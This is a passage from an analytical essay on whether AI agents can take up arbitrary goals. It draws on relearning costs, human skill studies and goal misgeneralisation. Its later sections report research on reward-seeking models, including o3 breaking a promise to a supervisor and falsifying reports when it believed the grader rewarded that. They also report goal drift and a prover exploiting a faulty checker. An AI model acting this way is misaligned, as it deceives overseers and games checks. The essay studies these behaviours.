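| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | lower | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
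| Matrix program on an H100 chip, microseconds | lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Attention program on an MI300X chip, microseconds | lower | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |

How much the training helped depends on the problem. On Erdős's problem, sampling without training beat the old record by over a third of the trained model's margin. On the H100, the trained model's program ran 4.6 times as fast as the untrained model's best program. The untrained model's program was also slower than the fifth-best human entry. In two of the five rows, the trained model didn't beat the best earlier result.

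Some of the advantage comes from search, because the untrained attempts all started from scratch while TTT-Discover built on its earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve, a search program that reuses solutions but doesn't change the model's weights. It reached 1.50719 on the first autocorrelation inequality, which closes about 40% of the gap. Many of its attempts ran out of space before the model finished answering, so it might have done better with more space.

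In the formula E + R + n × c, n is 1 here. TTT-Discover's trained network isn't needed after it finds a single solution, so that solution has to be worth all the training. Keeping R small is therefore important. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces R by training only a small model that suggests high-level changes, while a much larger model with frozen weights writes the solutions. *CURIO* (2026) describes search and weight updates as complementary, so developers can use both.

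### Whether the strongest models still need it

In formal mathematics, frozen models can now do much of what used to require training on each problem. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose language models little more than a connection to Lean. A model edits a proof, sees the errors and submits the result to a checker. If the checker rejects it, the model condenses the session into notes on what it has proved, what failed and which known results might help, then continues from the same file.

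With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this loop solved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad in one run each. It also settled eight of 236 research problems that a public collection listed as open. In successful runs, adapting to a problem took up to 95 hours and 1,123 rounds of notes, so the system was learning a good deal about the problem, but it stored what it learned as text.

The results also weaken the case for some specialised engineering. For the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, an earlier project designed a workflow with several cooperating agents and a $1,000 budget. GPT-5.2 solved it in the plain loop for $81.52. *Eureka* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model with no task-specific training, proved 670 of 672 Putnam problems and 850 of 866 statements about computer programs. Across the paper's eight benchmarks, first runs proved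 83.4% of the entries, and restarting from saved work raised this to 94.2%.

In *h1*, an open-weight model matched AlphaProof's 50 successes on 100 research problems with known solutions, for less than $0.30 per problem. AlphaProof's score came from *Formal Conjectures*, which ran it without its test-time training, so the comparison doesn't test whether a frozen model can replace that training.

AlphaProof Nexus, a newer DeepMind system, is a better test of whether special machinery is necessary. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes how the system's agents, which run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, improve a shared pool of unfinished proofs and can hand individual gaps to AlphaProof. The system resolved nine open Erdős problems. According to *Eureka*, a basic loop of writing and checking solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones. The special machinery therefore wasn't necessary for those problems,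 though it saved money.

This doesn't show that weight updates are now useless. TTT-Discover achieved its large gain on the H100 with a much weaker model than GPT-5.6 Sol. A stronger model might write a fast program without this extra training, or it might benefit from the training just as much.

### What developers pay in advance

The model takes a new objective from a paragraph of instructions instead of days of computation per game, but developers may have done most of the necessary training in advance, by pretraining it on an enormous amount of human writing. In that case, a new objective needs little extra training only if it resembles something that people have already written about.

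Kripner and Straka's estimates show how easily the computation used for general training beforehand is left out of the total. ReProver, an earlier theorem prover, started from a small Google language model whose pretraining took about three quarters of all the computation behind ReProver. BFS-Prover started from a larger model whose pretraining took roughly 2,000 times as much computation as the whole of NanoProof, a prover that Kripner and Straka trained from scratch. For AlphaProof, general training and the translation of its practice problems took 180,000 TPU-days. Spread over the 244 problems in one test set, that is about 740 TPU-days each, more than the 500 for training on the problem itself.

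In Moalla and colleagues' unchanged loop, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a spending limit of $25 per problem to solve 66 of the 100 research problems with known solutions, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved as many with a limit below $9. Better prior training is probably the main reason each new problem cost less, although the two models' prices per word also differ.

Most of the computation clearly went into the earlier, general training rather than the training on a single problem. There is also some evidence that this earlier training helps more with familiar subjects. Another system handled plane geometry in place of AlphaProof because Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, covered it poorly. On the first autocorrelation inequality, gpt-oss-120b made much of its progress by following ideas from an earlier human paper. Its fast H100 program used an existing software library for the heaviest multiplication,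 and the contest's organisers judged its strategy similar to that of the best human entries but better executed.

However, knowledge of familiar subjects can also serve unfamiliar final goals. An agent could use what people have written about metallurgy, contract law and programming to make paperclips or to cure a disease. It would not help with the steps unique to a goal nobody has pursued. A designer couldn't fix this just by changing the training data, as they could with a narrow set of meta-learning tasks, because the relevant writing doesn't exist and somebody would have to do the research first. As with missing engineering work, though, this handicap reflects what people have studied so far, not a difficulty in combining the goal with intelligence.

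### Objectives that nobody intended

When AlphaProof's methods appeared in *Nature* in 2025, some experts expected such systems to stay close to familiar material. In Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), the computer scientist Teodoro Calonge said that AI would very likely fail on a problem whose solution was unlike anything in its database. Ramón López de Mántaras saw no sign that the approach would extend to advanced research, even in the medium term. Less than a year later, h1 had settled its eight open problems, which is strong evidence against the view that pretrained models can only repeat known solutions. It did not settle the other 228, but people had not solved those either.

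Two of the eight come from Written on the Wall II, a list of computer-generated conjectures about networks of points and lines. One of them bounds the size of a certain set of points by a formula that hardly anyone would have thought to prove. Moalla and colleagues also found objectives that existed only because of a mistake. For example, the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture lacked a necessary condition, so it was false, and their system disproved it. A model that could only repeat the famous proof could not have settled this version.

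These objectives are unusual, but every statement uses concepts that Lean's users had already defined, and the same checker accepts or rejects every proof. The evidence therefore resembles that from XLand, where agents handled new combinations of familiar parts.

An invented objective outside mathematics would need its own checker, and new checkers have faults. Even an established tool for running Lean once accepted some invalid proofs, and Kripner and Straka's prover exploited the flaw to "prove" 12 problems incorrectly. The researchers caught the errors because the full version of Lean rejected those proofs. Someone writing the first checker for a new goal would have no second one to compare it with.

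## Human studies: what people pay to learn a new skill

People are the standard example of general intelligence, but nobody is born able to play chess or the violin. People learn such skills one at a time, and psychologists have measured how long it takes. If a person can need thousands of hours to learn each difficult skill and still count as generally intelligent, then slow relearning doesn't by itself show that a machine lacks general intelligence.

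### The hours behind a chess master

In *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, Gobet and Campitelli (2007) surveyed 104 Argentinian players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters. The players estimated how many hours a week they spent on chess, alone and with others, in each year of their chess careers. Old rating lists showed when the better players reached 2,200 Elo, the usual threshold for a master.

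In Gobet and Campitelli's study, 34 chess players practiced for an average of 11,053 hours to become masters, or more than ten years at 20 hours a week. The fastest took 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608. Some players had practiced for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. People's memories of their practice are not very reliable, but Gobet and Campitelli think it very unlikely that errors alone explain an eightfold spread. The time needed to retrain evidently depends on the learner as well as the objective.

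Starting age also seems to matter. Of the players who took up chess seriously by the age of 12, 24% reached international level, compared with 2% of those who started later. Early starters had higher ratings even after the researchers controlled for total practice. This may be because young brains adapt more easily. If so, people resemble the neural networks that lose plasticity, though the causes may be quite different.

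AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, about 4,000 times as many as a master would have played by spending all 11,053 hours on one-hour games. With ten-minute games, the ratio would be about 660. But a chess player's hours also include reading books, working with a coach and going over lost games with stronger opponents, so they contain lessons from many games that other people played. AlphaZero had no such help, and it ended up far stronger than a 2,200-rated master. Its training took only nine hours, though it used thousands of chips and much more experience than a person needs.

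### The dispute over deliberate practice

In 1993 the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues argued that differences in expert performance largely reflect differences in deliberate practice, meaning training designed to improve performance. *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014) tested this by combining 88 studies. According to the corrected results in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020), deliberate practice explained 14% of the variance in performance overall, 24% in games and 1% in professions.

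Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, object that the 88 studies included many activities that were not deliberate practice. As originally defined, deliberate practice requires a qualified teacher who sets individual goals, and a student who gets immediate feedback and tries again. When they kept only studies that met stricter criteria, practice explained 29% of the variance in performance, or 61% after they corrected for unreliable measurements. Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson had earlier cited some of the excluded studies as evidence for deliberate practice.

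Both sides agree that each person has to train, though they disagree about why some people become better than others. Hambrick and colleagues call it uncontroversial that people acquire expertise gradually and that training can improve performance enormously. Ericsson and Harwell reject the popular rule that expertise takes 10,000 hours, and mention an estimate of 25,000 hours for winning international piano competitions. On either view, expertise in a new field usually takes thousands of hours.

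### Whether chess skill transfers

Much of what a chess master knows is useless outside chess. According to *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017), masters rely on tens of thousands of "chunks", meaningful arrangements of pieces that they recognise at a glance. Someone who takes up medicine after chess has to learn a different set of patterns.

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. This might be because chess improves cognitive ability, or because people with higher ability are more likely to take it up. Sala and Gobet combined experiments in which children received chess lessons, and found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations on cognitive and school tests. But in most of these experiments the comparison group had no new activity, so the benefit could have come from the excitement of starting one. Only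 one experiment gave the comparison group an alternative activity, and its benefit was 0.10. For music lessons, the benefit fell from 0.25 to 0.03 when the comparison group had an alternative activity.

A reanalysis in *Near and far transfer* disputes a later version of the music result, finding a significant benefit of about 0.23. For chess, one well-controlled experiment can't rule out a modest effect, but there is little reason to expect a large one.

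This is good evidence that human experts depend on specialised heuristics, as all capable agents must according to the objection to orthogonality. The general part of human intelligence seems to be the ability to learn. Sala and Gobet report that stronger chess players tend to have higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. Learning chess doesn't seem to raise that ability much. However, the experiments that taught children chess measured test scores and schoolwork, not how quickly the children could learn another board game.

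### The first fifteen minutes

People become competent much faster than they become expert. In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited people online to play one of four Atari games they had never played. The participants knew which keys to use but had to work out the rules themselves.

People scored better than random play within a minute. In three of the four games, some reached the level of DeepMind's professional tester, who had practised for two hours, within 15 minutes. In every game, people took a few minutes to pass the score that DDQN, an improved version of DQN, reached after 115 hours of play, and in two games they passed its score after 920 hours. The graphs show each person's best score so far, which slightly overstates human performance, but not enough to explain such a large gap.

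DDQN also had to learn to see, which people could already do. To account for this, the researchers compared how fast each improved from the same score, and people still learned much faster. But DDQN is an old algorithm, and EfficientZero later reached roughly the human level with about as much practice as DeepMind's tester had.

The researchers then changed what people knew before playing Frostbite, a game about building an igloo.

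| Condition | Participants | Average score in the first game |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71 | 356 |
| Animals blurred beyond recognition | 63 | 417 |
| Watched a skilled player for under two minutes | 72 | 1,144 |
| Read the instruction manual | 72 | 1,848 |

Blurring made no significant difference. Knowing that something is a bird doesn't help much, since a bird could be food or an enemy. The manual helped most, even though it didn't show players how to move, which suggests that people learn by building a model of the game and planning with it.

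Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, extended the comparison to 300 people and 90 simpler games, with 20 people per game. Every object was a plain coloured block, and the colours varied between players. The researchers measured

learning efficiency = (levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

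DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 of the 90 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In one game the player has to fetch a key and reach an exit while avoiding monsters. People could finish it in 500 steps, while DDQN needed 100,000 to win four levels and never won the fifth. A small change of objective, requiring three keys instead of one, added far more steps for DDQN than for people. People could still finish within 2,000 steps, but DDQN took 800,000 just to reach the third level.

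The team also built a program, EMPA, that infers the rules of a game, tests them by touching unfamiliar objects, and plans using the most probable rules. Its efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 games. But EMPA received a list of the objects on the screen and represented the rules in the same language the designers used to write the games, so engineers had supplied much of what a more general learner would need to discover.

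Tsividis and colleagues note that people can use what they learn about a game for a different goal, such as losing as quickly as possible. EMPA's design would make such goals easy to specify, though the experiments didn't test them.

### A game without familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people's speed at a new task depends on priors, the knowledge and assumptions they bring to it. They designed a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that looked different but had the same rules and the same shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

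| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As above with textures, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain-block objects hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
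| All these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 |

Without the visual cues, people took 11 times as long, an average of 20 minutes, and moved almost at random. So many gave up before finishing that the researchers more than doubled the pay to encourage people to continue, and the average probably understates the difficulty.

To check that the altered games weren't simply more complicated, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on versions of a smaller game. Hiding the objects or their meanings made no significant difference, but the agent took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network has a built-in tendency to treat similar patterns alike.

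What people already know about how things look explains only part of their advantage over the agent. In one pair of small games, people needed about 3,000 actions with normal pictures and 6,500 with uninformative ones. The agent needed about 4 million for each, some 600 times as many as people needed with the uninformative pictures. Even with those pictures, people still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals.

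The same priors can also hurt performance. In another game, a robot stood near a princess, and the researchers had hidden rewards elsewhere. All 30 participants assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Misleading pictures also slowed people down more than plain blocks did, which is an example of negative transfer in humans.

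### Intelligence as efficient learning

A fast learner may be intelligent or may already know most of the answer. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, tried to separate the two in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. Leaving out an average over possible courses of training, the formula is

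intelligence = average over tasks of [ value of the skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

Suppose two learners reach the same skill level on a task with a difficulty of 60. One starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge and needs 20 units of experience, so its score is 60 ÷ (10 + 20) = 2. The other starts with 50 units of knowledge and needs 10 units of experience, so its score is 60 ÷ (50 + 10) = 1. By this measure, the second learner is half as intelligent on this task, even though it needed less experience to learn it.

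Under this definition, how much relearning a system needs is part of how intelligent it is. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. The result also depends on which tasks are averaged. Chollet recommends comparing general AI with people, with both starting from similar priors. An average over arbitrary objectives might rank the same learners differently.

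### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 Chollet's organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, released *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark based on this idea. It consists of short games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player the rules or how to win.

For each level that an AI system completes,

level score = (actions a person needs ÷ actions the AI system needs)²

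The human figure is roughly the number of actions taken by a mid-ranked player among those who completed the level on their first attempt. If that person needs 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than people. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking between moves does not lower the score. The score therefore measures how much experience a system uses but not how much computation, even though testing a strong model on the full set could cost tens of thousands of dollars at launch.

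Ten members of the public tried each game, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The foundation kept only games that at least two of the ten could finish, so these games, like chess, had to be learnable by people to be included. Its finding that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person could finish them all.

At launch, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives a standard score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.2 had finished every level with the same relative efficiency, that score would mean it used about 13% more actions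 than the human baseline.

The best models now learn these games from about as little experience as people do, but it is harder to say how much preparation this took. The adapted setup may include some engineering for this kind of task, which can make a large difference. In the foundation's early tests, a specially built program around Claude Opus 4.6 raised its score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another. Developers can also train models on large numbers of similar games. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning even though the prompt didn't mention it. Such training would count as priors or experience in Chollet's formula, but the benchmark's score leaves it out.

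### Whether evolution and upbringing count

The human side of the comparison also leaves out the preparation people had before the task. Tsividis and colleagues attribute people's useful assumptions to evolution, development and culture, and leave open how much comes from each. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that babies have a basic notion of objects at two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but can't tell a safe step from a cliff until about 18 months. Losing the earliest of these abilities slowed players most.

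Suppose a person spends 100,000 waking hours growing up and uses what they learned in 1,000 later skills (both numbers are invented). Divided equally, that is 100 hours per skill. This adds less than 1% to the time a typical master spends on chess, but it is 400 times as long as 15 minutes spent learning an Atari game. With these numbers, upbringing is a small part of the total learning time for expertise and nearly all of it for quick learning.

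Evolution is harder to count because it worked through countless ancestors rather than through anything one learner did. Chollet's formula avoids the problem by counting the relevant knowledge a learner starts with, however long that knowledge took to produce. A fair comparison of total resources that includes a language model's pretraining should also include a person's upbringing, and probably evolution. Someone who only wants to know what learning the next skill will take can leave all of these out.

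Past preparation also makes no difference when the same person chooses between two objectives, unless it suits one better than the other. Human priors do suit some objectives better, as shown by the players who went straight to the princess. But they also help people pursue objectives they don't value for their own sake. Nearly everyone in the video-game experiments was working for a few dollars, and most learned within minutes to pursue objectives they had never cared about before.

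## Is the agent the trained system or the system with its learning process?

Silver and colleagues trained a second AlphaZero network from random weights to play shogi, and the first network, trained on chess, still couldn't play it. If the agent includes the training process, AlphaZero is one agent that learned both games, just as a violinist who takes up chess is still the same person. If the agent is only the trained network, there are two agents, each of which can play one game.

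### Two answers

The agent could be just the trained network and the program that runs it. AlphaZero's chess player then has one narrow skill, and the generality belongs to its makers, who have the learning algorithm and the chips. If the agent also includes the learning process, it can play chess, shogi and Go, but it needs hours or days on thousands of chips to learn a new game, and somebody has to give it the rules and a way to score the result.

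In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise two habits that make the trained system seem like the agent. Researchers model environments more than agents, and they treat learning as finding the solution to a task instead of as adaptation. If learning ends with a solution, it is natural to call that solution the agent.

Defining the agent as the trained system fits orthogonality in design. The makers do the training before the agent exists, as Armstrong's super-agent did, so slow relearning isn't a defect in the agent. If the agent also includes its learning process, the same agent takes on each new objective and the retraining time limits what it can do, which bears on orthogonality at runtime.

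The choice also changes how efficient an agent looks, which matters for the strong form. In the earlier example of two agents that differed only in how much training they needed, the one that needed ten times as much was 18% as efficient as the other after a thousand decisions. That figure counts training as part of the agent's activity. If training happens before the agent exists, the two are equally efficient. Either way of counting is reasonable, but an argument has to use the same one throughout. Otherwise it could credit a single agent with both the speed of AlphaZero's chess network, which is narrow, and the generality of its training process, which is slow, although nobody built a system with both.

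### People and language models

People are better described as systems that include their learning process, because the same brain learns a skill and uses it. Someone who lost the ability to form lasting memories might still play the violin well, but would have lost much of what makes people generally intelligent. Even for people, the boundary is not perfectly clear, since chess players also learn from coaches and books, though a coach is presumably outside the player if AlphaZero's engineers are outside the agent.

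People can also choose new objectives for themselves, because they already want things that a new skill might help them get. AlphaZero's training code has no goal until someone supplies a reward, so until then it is closer to a tool for producing agents than to an agent.

A language model with fixed weights is an intermediate case. It can adapt to what it reads, much as an RL² agent adapts through its hidden state, so the trained network itself contains a learning process. The model is therefore fairly general even on its first answer. But what it learns this way lasts only as long as the text stays available, and learning a skill that notes can't convey requires changing the weights.

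An objective assigned by a user is also only text. Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that an agent working for a long time without oversight may gradually depart from its assigned objective, and that the early signs can be subtle. A model that can accept almost any objective may therefore not reliably keep to the one it is given.

### Learning after deployment

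Developers of today's large language models generally freeze the weights before release and later replace the model with a new version. Between releases, the model can use notes and stored documents, but its work doesn't change its weights.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues tested. He co-wrote that research, and his company depends on his being right. The experiments described earlier used sequences of image-recognition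 tasks, which are very different from a deployed assistant's work with millions of users.

If continual learning works at that scale, it will be hard to say that the agent is the trained system, because the system will never finish training.

### Agents that start their own training

An agent that can launch training runs can use the learning process as a tool. Current models can do this to some extent, as they did in Epoch AI's experiment. Such an agent could also supply the new objective. For example, a paperclip maximiser that needed to negotiate for ore could build a negotiation simulator, choose a score and start training.

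A trained system that needs a new skill could train a separate network and use it as a tool, which would leave the system's own weights, and whatever goal they encode, unchanged. It could instead update its own weights, which might make the skill easier to combine with its other abilities but could change the goal the skill was supposed to serve.

A toy experiment gives some idea of how unpredictable the second option can be. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, choose its own reward. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and scored each answer from 0 to 9, and the training procedure used that score as the reward. Zhong ran this 60 times with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, one type talked like a party loyalist, and another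 praised its own answers as worth "a full Band 10/10".

The model started with no clear standard for its scores. When Zhong tested it before training, it named a single number in only 71 of 248 responses, and 42 of those were 9. Small random differences may therefore have determined which answers the training reinforced. The model also had no particular goal to protect. A more capable agent might choose its rewards much more carefully, but control over the reward was not enough to make the outcome predictable.

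### Base objectives and learned objectives

The discussion so far has assumed that training on an objective produces an agent with that objective as its goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues questioned this for cases in which training produces a network that carries out its own search for good actions. The base objective is the one used to score the network in training, and the learned objective, which they call the mesa-objective, is the one the network uses in its own search. The two can differ as long as the network scores well in training. The usual analogy is evolution, which selected people for reproducing, but people tend to care more about food and love than about maximising the number of their descendants.

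Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes a related point without assuming that the network searches for anything. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations need not refer to reward. Betley's *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026) quotes an example, credited to Turner, of an AI that grabs trash whenever its trash detector activates near the centre of its view. Such an AI could earn a lot of reward for tidying up without having any concept of reward or of a tidy room.

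### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced such a mismatch. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently.

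This is goal misgeneralisation. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, defines it as a case where the agent acts as if it is maximising some other reward R′ in both the training and test environments, but this also maximises the true reward R only in training. The goals "run right" and "get the coin" earned the same score in every training level, so the score could not distinguish between them.

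Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level to find out what it had learned. Its value function was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but its policy kept moving it right in all 114 trials. The agent's two main heuristics apparently encoded different goals, and neither was the coin.

In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and received a reward only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, half of them useless, before opening the last chest, as if keys were valuable in themselves.

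The mismatch in CoinRun was fairly easy to reduce. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. But the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate. For a complicated goal, a designer might not know the alternatives.

These results don't refute the weak form of the thesis, since an agent that pursues the coin is clearly possible, but they show a gap in the argument from relearning. AlphaZero's victories show that training can produce great skill at chess, shogi and Go, but a player would get the same results whether or not it valued winning for its own sake. A high score is therefore not enough to support Armstrong's claim that some pattern of reinforcement learning could train an agent to pursue any goal. The relearning experiments are more direct evidence that training can produce competence at many objectives than that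 it can instil any chosen final goal.

### Old goals after retraining

Counting the learning process as part of the agent raises another problem. If the agent keeps its weights when it takes up a new goal, it may also keep part of its old goal. AlphaZero avoided this by starting with fresh weights for each game it learned.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 12 agents, each to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then retrained copies of these agents on a second goal to make 96 more. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. For each of 276 pairs of objects, they put both in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, but features of the first goal often stayed attractive after retraining, even when the second goal didn't include them.

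Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until the goal's value reaches a threshold. Suppose every feature is equally easy to learn, all values start at zero, and the threshold is 2.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross | Red diamond in total | Red cross in total |
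|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The agent in the last row already values red, so red crosses begin the second stage with a value of 1. Training only has to add 1 more, which it divides between red and cross. The agent still values diamonds because the second set of mazes contains none, so training leaves their value unchanged. With these numbers, it would choose a red diamond over a red cross about 62% of the time, even though its latest training used only red crosses.

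Real features are not equally easy to learn. In these experiments crosses had the strongest influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The full model allows for this, and it correctly predicted which of two objects an agent preferred about 88% of the time. A version that used only the latest stage of training was right 77% of the time. The experiments used one type of network and one kind of maze, so the size of the effect could be quite different with other networks or environments.

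The results are also relevant to the strong form. A person paid to collect black objects would find them about as easy to care about as red ones, so by Arbital's standard the difference isn't part of the goal's difficulty. However, the difference may depend heavily on the learner and the objects. Brown and Young's agents generally cared more about shape than colour. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem or a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

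### Models that aim to please the grader

Instead of the intended goal, a language model can learn the more general goal of doing whatever the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They tested for this by changing those beliefs.

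The researchers took two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in code and users who preferred single ones. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = rate of double quotation marks in the first copy − rate in the second

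The users' opposite preference matters because without it, a model might write double quotation marks on the assumption that users wanted what the grader rewarded. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of these each model was trained to please.

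They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model needed a restricted tool to complete its task but had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise at these rates.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
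|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended largely on what it believed would be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, describes the same pattern in a test about falsifying regulatory reports. Across the coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while preferences between the other authorities changed much less.

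It isn't clear how widely this applies. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. The original study also doesn't show that approval was o3's final goal, because its definition of reward-seeking deliberately includes models that pursue approval either for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

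Varied training may encourage reward-seeking. Suppose developers spread 10,000 training attempts over 100 environments, each of which rewards a different habit. Training can reinforce each habit in only about 100 attempts, but it can reinforce the strategy of working out what the grader rewards in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring why traits become more or less common during training. Such measurements could test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Varied training also made XLand's agents and meta-learners better at new objectives, so if it does encourage reward-seeking, developers may struggle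 to get one effect without the other.

Training can probably instil better traits too. OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations that put honesty, fairness and openness to correction under pressure, and found evidence that the model also improved outside the training situations. But good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a model's final goals, because a model whose goal was a grader's approval would also try to do well in them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several similar goals such a model might pursue.

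A successful reward-seeker would be very flexible at runtime. If the agent is the trained system, the reward-seeker would be a single network that changed its behaviour as soon as it believed the grader would reward something else, with no retraining if it already had the necessary skills. It would resemble the people who learned video games for a few dollars. But its final goal would stay the same, so it would be evidence that a trained system can change objectives at runtime, not that it can change final goals.

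If the agent is the system with its learning process, more training could give it new skills and a better idea of what graders want without replacing its underlying goal. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker and a model that shares its developers' aims can behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so training has no difference to penalise. A developer could retrain a reward-seeker for one objective after another, and it could succeed at each without adopting any of them as a final goal.
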